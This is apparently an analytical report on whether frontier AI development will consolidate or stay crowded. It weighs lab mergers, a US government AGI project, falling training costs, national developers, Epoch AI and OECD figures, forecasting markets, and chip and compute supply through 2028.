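Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was the group's best guess at what would happen next at each point. A chain of best guesses can still be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The timing is also uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that outperforms humans at everything, but their median estimates were later. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower than in the story. At that slowest pace, going from an AI that outperforms the best coders to one that is much better than humans at every cognitive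 task would take 45 months instead of nine, ending in December 2030.

### Mergers by agreement

The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described three possible endgames for AI to his staff in October 2026. The first was an international inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to enforce safety standards. The second was a merger of the main labs, or an organisation through which they would all release their models to participating countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan" because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested something like it about ten years earlier, modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. In the third, the first developer to achieve recursive self-improvement would use its economic power to take computing power away from everyone else, or, in Altman's words, to "melt everyone else's GPUs".

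Long Yue's *Altman Sets Out Three "Endgames" for AI* (2026) reports that Altman favoured the inspectorate, which OpenAI's leaders had proposed in 2023. He named the third endgame the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said he had included it only for completeness. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames* quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." Some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to people there.

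These were options for governing AI, and Altman attached no probabilities to them. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which one to push for. The option he preferred would not reduce the number of developers.

The best argument for a merger is that the labs would no longer have to race each other. They could delay a model for safety reasons without losing customers to a rival, and they would pay for one training run instead of several. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a limited version of this idea. It commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. While still at OpenAI, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping this "merge-and-assist" clause, according to an account quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*.

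However, each lab may do better if the others merge without it. The economists Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds analysed this problem in 1983. With $K$ at 400 and $F$ at 16, three labs in Cournot's model each make a profit of 9. If two of them merge, the merged firm and the remaining lab each make about 28.4. If all three merge and nobody new enters, they make 84 in total, or 28 each. The third lab therefore makes slightly more by staying out, even though joining would triple its original profit.

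Altman faced a milder form of this in September. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he told staff OpenAI might slow development together with several other labs, but that some might not agree. In the October talk, he said OpenAI couldn't risk losing ground to competitors. If the labs struggle to agree on a slower pace, they are unlikely to agree on a merger, which would require their leaders to give up much more. *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes the present race among around five companies and between two superpowers as the worst case from Hassabis's point of view.

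### A project run by the state

A single developer could also be left if a government forced the labs together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted this in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected only two or three leading players to remain by the time AGI was close. He thought the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into it. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He stressed that he was predicting this, whether or not it was a good idea.

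If AI far more capable than humans would make existing weapons obsolete, he can't imagine the government leaving it to a start-up, any more than it would have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He thinks private companies can't protect their models from Chinese intelligence and that their chief executives shouldn't control such a weapon. He also expects the government to react late and then suddenly, as it did to Covid-19, perhaps after AI hacks a critical system or officials discover how thoroughly China has infiltrated the labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar security case. It claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and notes that a US congressional commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

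Kannegieter (2024) argues in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his account makes a race for national survival more likely by telling governments they are already in one.

A more basic problem for the forecast is that a government can control the labs without merging them. Aschenbrenner compares the arrangement he has in mind to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which are still separate companies. Events in 2026 have looked more like that relationship than like the Manhattan Project. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, as ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026) reported, but it wanted unrestricted military use of Claude, not a merger. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported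 that the White House later asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, partly because of the model's hacking abilities.

Aschenbrenner's window runs until 2028, and he expected the government to be slow. But a project on the scale he describes would need Congress, and according to Infobae the administration's new Superintelligence Force has explicitly ruled out seeking new legislation. He also expects China to mount a formidable effort of its own, so even if the project went ahead, there would be at least two.

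## The forecast that the frontier will stay crowded

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. The number of available text models rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. People who expect the frontier to stay crowded think the number of capable developers will hold steady or keep growing, because methods spread, old capabilities get cheaper to reproduce, governments pay for national developers and customers want more than one supplier.

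### Shared methods and falling costs

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) points out that by autumn 2024 many models had overtaken GPT-4 on a widely used test of general knowledge. In 2023 OpenAI had looked as if it might become impossible to catch. Google had seemed just as far ahead in the 2010s, before OpenAI passed it. The think tank cep, which had also worried that one winner might take the whole market, admitted in *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* that foundation models had become "notably more competitive than we anticipated".

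Open-weight models help capabilities spread because newcomers can build on other developers' work. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reported figures from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models. In spring 2026 the best open model scored 54, up from 22 a year earlier, and the best closed model scored 60. But even Mozilla puts closed models ahead on the hardest problems, and a company that only adapts another developer's model doesn't add to the number of independent frontier developers.

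Falling costs matter even for companies that train from scratch. Suppose better algorithms divide the computing needed for a given capability by $a$ each year, and a dollar buys $h$ times as much computing as the year before. Reproducing a model $t$ years later then costs

$$\text{original cost} \times \frac{1}{(ah)^t}$$

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives estimates of 1.8 to 5.3 for $a$ and about 1.3 for $h$. At those rates, another developer that knew the best methods could repeat a $100 million training run three years later for between $300,000 and $8 million.

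But the leader's spending grows too. In Epoch AI's median projection, investment in the largest training run triples every year. A follower that learned every new method immediately but had a flat budget would increase its effective computing power by a factor of $ah$ a year, while the leader's would grow by $3ah$. The follower's models would still get much better every year, but if the two started level, the leader would be training with 27 times as much effective computing power after three years. Faster algorithmic progress doesn't narrow this gap, because $a$ cancels out.

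### National developers

Governments have a reason to fund AI developers that investors would not back. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, argued in a column covered in ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* that Europe can't rely on models whose owners can raise prices or withdraw access. Anthropic cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and later restored it, and Mensch complained that nobody had asked Europeans. Mistral would benefit if governments agreed with him, but the dependence he describes is real. Britain has set up a £500 million fund for AI start-ups. In Switzerland, a public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

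The European Union's planned AI funding is small by the standards of the frontier. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* describes how the plans shrank from a headline figure of €50 billion to €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", and then to a direct EU contribution of up to €4.12 billion in the regulation that took effect in January 2026. The contribution can cover at most 17% of capital spending, and at that share the full amount would support about €24 billion of construction. Epoch AI's median projection is that a single developer will spend $200 billion on the hardware for its largest training run in 2030.

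CCIA Europe, a trade body with mostly American members, estimates that sovereign AI would cost the EU €115 billion over ten years, about six times the EU's own upper estimate. Its members have an interest in making independence look expensive. But even €11.5 billion a year would not pay for a cluster of the size Epoch AI projects. Public money at these levels can keep national developers in business, but it probably won't put them at the frontier.

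### Customers with several suppliers

Asoni and colleagues surveyed business leaders in May 2025 through the mailing list of Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. They asked whether respondents' organisations used generative AI, what they used it for, what held them back, and which models and cloud providers they used. They got 323 qualified respondents, a response rate of 0.5%. Nearly a third were board members or top executives, and 58% were in the United States.

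Eighty-seven percent of the organisations used generative AI. Of those 281 users, 80.4% had more than one model and 38.4% had four or more. The share with several models was highest in technology, at 91.2%, and lowest in manufacturing, at 68.8%. Asoni and colleagues interpret the use of several models as a way for customers to avoid being locked in to one supplier.

People who join such a mailing list and then answer a survey about AI are probably keener on it than most managers, so the true share may well be lower. The survey also counted models but did not measure how much an organisation spent on each, so a company that does nearly all its work with Claude and occasionally tries Gemini counts as having two. Many respondents listed both ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models at the time, so some of these respondents may have had fewer independent suppliers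 than they thought.

Three of the four researchers work at Charles River Associates, an economics consultancy, and have advised Microsoft during competition investigations into its partnership with OpenAI and its hiring of Inflection's staff. The fourth, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council after the team had collected the data. They disclose all of this, but a finding that the market is competitive is still convenient for Microsoft.

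Their economic argument is independent of the survey. Search engines and social networks became concentrated partly because they were free, so a newcomer couldn't undercut them. AI models cost money to run and developers charge for them, so a newcomer can compete on price as well as quality.

Even if the survey is accurate, it is better evidence against a monopoly than for a crowded frontier, because customers could still use several suppliers if only three or four developers remained. The same survey found that 47.4% of the 171 respondents who answered the cloud question used more than one cloud provider, and cloud computing is Amodei's example of a market with few leaders. Mozilla goes further than most customers by letting Firefox users choose from many models, recently including Mistral Small 4. That gives smaller developers some business, but not enough to pay for a frontier training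 run.

### Gahntz's four scenarios

Models become more alike as methods spread, and more companies can build them as costs fall. Either can happen without the other, and Gahntz builds four scenarios by asking how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Number of developers | Who profits most from AI |
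|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many | Companies that build or distribute applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large ones | Owners of infrastructure |
| Big AI | No | High | A few with the capital of a hyperscaler | Frontier developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general-purpose work | Low | Many, each strong in its own field | Companies with proprietary data and close ties to an industry |

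In Generic AI, training and running capable models becomes much cheaper, and more companies catch up with the frontier. Gahntz compares the models to medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only "a few capital-intensive players" can afford to produce them. In Big AI, scaling keeps working, and each generation needs more computing power, private data and money than the last. In Specialized Frontiers, general-purpose models become largely interchangeable, and lasting leads exist only in fields where data is hard to get. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios.

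Only Generic AI clearly has a crowded frontier of general-purpose models. A company with the best model for designing engines would be a winner in Specialized Frontiers, but not a frontier developer in the sense used here. Brent Crude AI matters more, because people often treat commoditisation as a reason to expect many developers, but this scenario combines it with only a few. *The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish think tank Funcas, forecasts something like this. It argues that as performance differences shrink, scale and access to finance matter more, and only companies that can sustain massive investment can compete.

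Gahntz claims that the assumptions behind the frontier developers' very high valuations hold only in Big AI. Investors are paying for large future profits, and in the other scenarios most of the profits go to somebody else. But investors could reasonably accept such valuations even if they thought Big AI was unlikely. Suppose a developer would be worth $3 trillion in Big AI and $300 billion in each of the other scenarios. If Big AI has a 25% chance, the expected value is $975 billion, so an investor could sensibly pay close to $1 trillion while thinking the developer will probably be worth only $300 billion.

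Developers might also profit from products built on top of interchangeable models, as Narayanan and Kapur expect. Von Thun (2026) argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that developers are trying to do this with personal agents, which shop, send emails and make bookings for their users. An agent that knows someone's preferences and has access to their calendar and bank is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Von Thun runs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and he thinks today's fierce competition could soon give way to a monopoly or an oligopoly. If he is right about agents, developers' valuations could hold up even without a lasting lead in models.

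Gahntz doesn't say which of the four scenarios is most likely, and he advises governments to prepare for all of them. He is a fellow at Mozilla, which has a commercial partnership with Mistral, although he writes in a personal capacity.

### Counting models above a threshold

Epoch AI projects that by 2030 developers will have released 235 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which sounds like a very crowded frontier.

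To get the number, Epoch AI first estimates the size of the largest training run in each year. It multiplies the money invested in hardware by the computing each dollar buys and by the length of the run. On current trends, the result grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then estimates how many notable models (those that are state of the art, expensive, widely used, highly cited or historically significant) will come out each year. It assumes their sizes relative to the largest run will follow the pattern of 2010–2024, adjusted for how many models it expects near the top. It then draws models at random from this distribution and counts those above the threshold.

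Epoch AI repeats this for three scenarios:

| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | Total above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

The total of 235 is cumulative, and a single company can contribute many models to it, so it doesn't show how many developers there will be. Twelve developers that each released four such models a year from 2025 to 2029 would produce 240. Even in the conservative scenario, where Epoch AI assumes that only one or two developers sustain the highest level of investment, the total reaches 61. Epoch AI doesn't claim to have forecast the number of developers, and lists such a forecast as useful future work.

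Most of the 235 models would also be far from the frontier by 2030. The first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it will be about 2,000 times as large after five years. A developer that trained its first 10^26 model in early 2030 would therefore be using about a two-thousandth of the leader's computing power, but its model would still count towards the total, as Grok 3 did.

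In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from the world's total computing for AI, estimate how much of it goes into training released models, and divide that among models of different sizes. Their median forecast is 81 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. But they expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to barely change, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 and an interval of 7 to 35 for 2028.

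The stable number is more relevant to consolidation, but it counts models, not developers. Fifteen models a year could come from fifteen developers releasing one each or five releasing three each, so the median forecast is consistent with both a crowded frontier and the less crowded one Amodei forecasts.

The forecast also depends on an assumption about the number of developers. If the largest run uses half of the computing that goes into the year's released models, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it uses 5%, there is room for twenty. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, they treated every share between 5% and 50% as equally likely, so the median was 27.5%, with room for three developers. For 2025–2028 they lowered the median to about 16%, with room for six, because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. They gave xAI, Inflection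 and Mistral as examples of newcomers, but of these only xAI was near the frontier in the second half of 2026.

### Many competent developers and few leaders

The OECD's figures are a better test of the forecast that the frontier will stay crowded because they cover developers as well as models. In April 2026, only 8 of the 47 developers had a model on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning that no other model offered the same quality for less money. Three years earlier, only 2 developers did. Developers usually hold their place for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Competition therefore increased among the better developers as well as among those far behind.

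But a developer can reach this frontier with a cheap model that is much weaker than the best one, so fewer than eight developers are probably at the capability frontier. The OECD itself calls the market "highly oligopolistic". *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a Minnesota Law Review article that warns against antimonopoly measures in AI, describes the industry as highly innovative "despite having only a few players".

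Joining those few may also be getting harder. Bologa (2026) notes in *AI Antitrust* that the barriers to entry are rising. Money alone may not overcome them. AI chips used 9% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre production process in 2025, and Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* forecasts that they will use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers that a newcomer couldn't match in a reasonable time. A government or investor that funded a new frontier developer in 2027 might have to rent computing power from the companies it wanted to compete with.

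The crowded forecast would become much more plausible if spending on the largest training runs stopped growing, because a follower with a flat budget would stop falling further behind. The outcome would depend on why spending stopped growing. If extra computing no longer improves models much, followers can catch up and the result looks like Generic AI. If extra computing still improves models but progress disappoints investors, most developers may lose their funding before they catch up. Epoch AI's conservative scenario is closer to this second case.

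## How earlier forecasts turned out

Economists, investors and forecasting sites have been predicting the structure of the AI industry since at least 2023, so some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### The natural-monopoly forecast of 2023

In September 2023, when GPT-4 had been ahead for six months, the economists Vipra and Korinek forecast in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly and might end up with one producer or a small number. One reason was the high fixed cost of training. Another was that newcomers would struggle to get chips, data and experienced engineers, many of whom already worked for the leaders. The leaders had also stopped publishing their methods. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where chips and engineers were easier to find.

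Vipra and Korinek were partly answering a Google engineer whose memo leaked in May 2023. The engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, because small open models could approach larger ones by training on their outputs. Vipra and Korinek pointed to later research in which such imitations did well on general questions but lacked the larger models' breadth and depth.

Fourteen months later the same economists described a very different market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, reported that 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. The leaderboard shows people two models' answers to the same request, asks which is better, and turns the votes into ratings. The gap between two ratings, $\Delta$, gives the chance that the higher-rated model wins:

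$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model had a rating of 1,340 and the original GPT-4 had 1,186, so the newer model would beat the older one about 71% of the time. Google was 37 points behind OpenAI, so OpenAI's model would beat Google's only 55% of the time. xAI and Anthropic were close behind Google.

The 16 labs are weaker evidence against the 2023 forecast than they seem. GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, so most of the 16 were competing behind the frontier, where Vipra and Korinek had expected many competitors. The closeness of the top four labs was more surprising, although votes on chatbot answers can hide differences in how well models do harder work.

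xAI is the best test of their theory about entry. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months it was in the top three. That fits the claim that computing power is the main barrier, because Musk could pay for it. It fits badly with the emphasis on scarce talent and secret methods, which a new company overcame in a year and a half. Amodei relies on the same barrier when he says that know-how will keep newcomers out.

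The 2023 paper also gave too little weight to market growth. By 2024 Korinek and Vipra had added it to their analysis, and said it was unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster. In the Cournot model, the number of firms that can survive likewise depends on how fast training costs grow relative to the market.

Other parts of the forecast have held up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Vipra and Korinek listed as the leading developers in 2023, were in the top three places in November 2026. OpenAI also kept its customers longer than it kept its technical lead. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's OpenAI-based products received 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google received 7%.

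The forecast of monopoly had no date, so three years of competition don't refute it. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which competed fiercely and lost money for years before one or a few of them came to dominate. Almost anything that could have happened by now would fit a forecast of competition first and monopoly later.

### Mistral's plan for an oligopoly

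Mistral's founders reached a similar view in 2023, when they were trying to raise money. Their pitch to investors, *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo*, includes the heading "An oligopoly is shaping up." They expected most of the value in generative AI to go to the few companies that could build the models, because building them took thousands of powerful machines and an experienced team. They had a financial interest in this forecast because they were selling shares in a company with such a team. The pitch worked, and Mistral raised €105 million before it had a product, according to The Decoder.

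The founders were right that there would be an oligopoly, but their company has not become part of it. They aimed to offer the best technology within four years, by 2027. They planned to rent 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and claimed that their know-how would make training 10 to 100 times more efficient than public methods. They also thought that closed models would greatly limit how many customers OpenAI and its competitors could reach, but Anthropic's revenue from closed models is now tens of billions of dollars a year.

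One reason is that 16 developers had models better than GPT-4 by autumn 2024. In their budget, they had expected to raise another 200 million in the third quarter of that year to train such models.

### Sequoia's five finalists

Sequoia's 2024 list of "finalists" has done better. It named two pairs, Microsoft/OpenAI and Amazon/Anthropic, along with Google, Meta and xAI. According to Sequoia's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* (2025), these companies had matched GPT-4 and had enough capital to keep scaling, while others folded.

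All five were still building frontier models in late 2026, and they were the only developers to score within five points of the top in the second half of the year. The pairings are less accurate now, because Microsoft and Amazon release their own models.

By the time Sequoia wrote that article, it had changed its mind about consolidation because computing power seemed more abundant and Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek were competing on talent. None of the three came within five points of the lead in the second half of 2026, so Sequoia's original forecast has so far been more accurate than its revised one. The original forecast was also easier to make, because the companies Sequoia picked already had good models and rich backers.

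The forecasting company FutureSearch was more pessimistic about some of the finalists. Its article *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, first published in August 2026, said that even Google, Meta and xAI couldn't keep up. By November, Google was one point behind OpenAI.

### What the forecasting sites predicted

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast. In May 2023, three users posted the question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* The median answer was 5.2 in the winter of 2024–25, from 27 forecasters, and 6 by November 2025, from 67 forecasters. The middle half of the November forecast ran from 4.6 to 8.1. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the estimate was 6.5 about two weeks before the deadline.

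It is unclear what number Metaculus settled on, and the number depends heavily on how a frontier lab is defined. Manifold's copy of a companion question lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier labs in April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified if they had used about ten times as much training compute. So the questions count labs by the size of their training runs, regardless of how good their models are, and they count Microsoft separately from OpenAI.

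Other companion questions show how loose this is. Forecasters gave an 85% chance that a country that wasn't a democracy would have a frontier lab before 2026. That question (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved Yes on 6 September 2023, probably because a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B that day. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the $6ND$ rule gives $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Few people would have called it a rival to GPT-4. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), to which forecasters gave an 83% chance, resolved Yes in May 2024.

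Metaculus users correctly predicted that more organisations would train large models. Their forecast of six was also close if developers are counted by capability, since five were near the lead in the second half of 2026.

Forecasters have found it harder to predict successful newcomers. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many labs will become leading labs within two years of their founding. In an early copy of the question, 24 forecasters put the chance of none or one at 48.9%. In November 2025 two or three was the most likely answer, at 44.9%, compared with 40.8% for none or one. By June 2026 none or one was ahead again, at 49.8%, with two or three at 32.9%. Only 41 people had forecast by then, so a few of them could have caused these swings. The June forecast averages about two new leading labs if the midpoint of each range is used.

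FutureSearch's estimates imply fewer than two new leading labs by 2030. It forecast when each of six well-funded new labs would have a frontier model, usually defined as one of the five best on a recognised index. Its median dates range from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun founded. Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI are already more than two years old, and FutureSearch gives each of the other four less than a 10% chance of reaching the frontier within two years of its founding. If these estimates are right, two new leading labs by 2030 would probably have to include at least one that isn't on FutureSearch's list, unless Metaculus uses a looser definition of a leading lab.

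FutureSearch, which helped write the AI timelines behind *AI 2027*, expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of these newcomers has "anything serious". Some of the new labs are betting that today's language models will stop improving and that another method will overtake them. If these labs are right, FutureSearch's dates could be much too late.

In April 2025, Manifold's play-money market *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* stood at 90%. But traders were arguing about a loophole: if Meta released the best model openly, someone else's slightly adjusted copy might count as a new lab's work. With about a year left, no new lab has come close.

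The market on mergers is even less informative. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?* stood at 9%. It covered OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. An earlier copy of the page showed 47%. Only a dozen or so people had traded, for a total of 489 units of play money, so a single small bet could have moved the probability a long way.

OpenAI's clause promising to help a rival that gets close to AGI first is the closest thing to an existing merger plan. A question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) showed that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had such a clause at the start of 2025. Traders on Manifold gave a 2% chance that OpenAI would use its clause before 2026.

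### Exits, mergers and entries since 2023

The deals are better evidence than these markets. In the table, the exits come from Korinek and Vipra, most of the start-ups from FutureSearch, and the prices for Adept, Character.AI and xAI from press reports.

| Developer | What happened | Money involved | Ever at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind | Merged in April 2023 | None; Alphabet owned both | Yes |
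| Inflection AI | Licence-and-hire deal with Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Debatable |
| Adept | Licence-and-hire deal with Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | No |
| Character.AI | Licence-and-hire deal with Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | No |
| xAI | Founded March 2023; bought by SpaceX in February 2026 | Deal valued xAI at about $250 billion | Yes, by August 2024 |
| Mistral | Founded spring 2023 | €105 million first round | No |
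| DeepSeek | Founded 2023 | Funded by High-Flyer | Debatable |
| Reflection AI | Founded March 2024; first open-weight model in October 2026 | About $4.6 billion raised | No; scored 30 when fifth place was 54 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Founded June 2024; has released no model | About $8 billion raised | Not as far as outsiders know |
| Thinking Machines | Founded February 2025; first model is Inkling | More than $2 billion raised | No; Inkling started in thirteenth place |
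| Ineffable Intelligence | Founded late 2025 | $1.1 billion raised | No |
| AMI Labs | Founded late 2025 | About $1 billion raised | No |
| Discovery Loop | Founded August 2026 | First round still open in August | No |

Inflection and DeepSeek are debatable cases because both reported or showed results close to those of leading models. Shortly before the Microsoft deal, Inflection said its newest model came close to GPT-4 in the company's own tests. DeepSeek's R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests in January 2025.

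The only two leading labs to merge already belonged to the same company. SpaceX's purchase of xAI did not change the number of developers, and neither would a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which the press has reported as a possibility.

All three licence-and-hire deals happened within five months in 2024. Korinek and Vipra think the founders had realised how quickly the cost of competing was rising. Most of the companies that left had never reached the frontier. The leading group grew from Vipra and Korinek's three leaders of 2023 to five, as xAI entered and Meta caught up after starting well behind.

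If Inflection doesn't count, no frontier developer has left since September 2023. That sounds reassuring, but the sample is tiny. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each spent a little over three years at the frontier since then, and Meta and xAI a little over two, which makes about 14 developer-years in total. If developers leave at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing no exits in $T$ developer-years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at the usual standard:

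$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{14} \approx 0.21$$

At that rate, about two of today's five developers would remain after four years. If developers never leave, all five would remain. Counting Inflection as a single exit gives a rate of about 7% a year, which would leave just under four. The record is consistent with Amodei's forecast, but also with much more or much less consolidation.

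Even this range may be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that exits are independent. Developers depend on many of the same investors and suppliers, and all have been operating in a boom, so a shock that drove one out could easily drive out others.

There is just as little evidence about entry. Five of the start-ups in the table are more than two years old, and one, xAI, clearly reached the frontier within two years. One success in five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the chance that a similar start-up will do the same. The true figure is probably towards the lower end, because a list of well-known start-ups leaves out most of those that failed early.

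The two developers that clearly joined the leaders, xAI and Meta, had funding that most start-ups lack. Musk could finance xAI on a scale few founders can match, and Meta could pay for its models from advertising revenue. The start-up Reflection, by contrast, rents its computing power for $150 million a month from SpaceX, which owns xAI and can end the lease with 90 days' notice.

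## Whether smaller developers can keep up with the leaders

The money behind xAI and Meta suggests that computing power determines who can compete. If so, the number of frontier developers depends on how fast training costs rise and whether a developer with far fewer chips can compensate in other ways.

### What training costs and who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The cost has grown only 3.5-fold a year, because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

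Some of the growth in training compute came from longer runs. Epoch AI found that training time has increased 1.4-fold a year, and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027. Longer runs than that don't make economic sense. A developer that wanted to keep increasing its training compute fivefold a year would then have to increase the combined speed of its chips fivefold each year, up from about 3.6-fold, so the up-front cost of a cluster would rise even faster.

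The next table shows how much computing power each leading developer had at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (one is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip). The quantities come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which calls them tentative. Those for Google and Meta are based on rough guesses about how much of the parent company's hardware the AI lab uses. The bills for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports, and the other three are estimates based on OpenAI's cost per chip.

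| Developer | H100-equivalents | Owns or rents | Computing bill for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 1.9 million | Alphabet owns | about $18 billion |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | mostly rents | about $16 billion |
| Meta | about 1.1 million | mostly owns | about $10 billion |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | mostly rents | about $7 billion |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | mostly owns | about $6 billion |

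Together the five probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips. The largest site is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which xAI uses. It has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had in total a year ago. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

Owning the most chips in one place has not put xAI or Meta ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have done better with rented hardware. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2.

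### Why shortages favour early buyers

Epoch AI's compute study found that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight. Higher prices hurt every developer that rents chips, but the wait for new data centres hurts newcomers more. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a developer that ordered one in December 2026 could not use it until early 2029.

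Paying more doesn't necessarily get a developer scarce inputs sooner. Akimitsu points out that each scarce input is only a small part of the product's cost, so the danger is being unable to get it at all. If advanced packaging is 5% of the cost of an AI chip, doubling its price adds 5% to the chip's cost, which any serious developer would pay. But the chip can't be made without packaging, and firms that signed contracts earlier have already reserved most of the capacity. The same is true of high-bandwidth memory and of grid connections, which utilities can't provide as fast as data centre operators request them.

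A shortage can also push out a developer that has plenty of chips, because it raises what the developer could earn by renting them to someone else. xAI's deal with Anthropic could bring in almost as much each year as OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. Zvi wrote in late November that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute". If SpaceX took that advice, there would be one fewer frontier developer, even though the company could afford to continue.

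OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's working AI chips and had 15–20% of them at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Their growth would have to slow to the rate at which the industry can make chips long before then. Sustaining fourfold growth at that point would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from about $1 trillion.

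### How many developers could pay in 2028

The figures above allow a rough calculation of how many developers could afford a frontier training programme in 2028, meaning the final training run and all the experiments behind it. It uses these assumptions:

1. In 2025, staying at the frontier took a computing bill like Anthropic's, about $7 billion. Anthropic had the top-scoring model a year later.
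2. The bill rises by 3.5 times a year, the measured growth rate for the cost of training.
3. Every developer divides its computing between training and serving customers in the same proportion.
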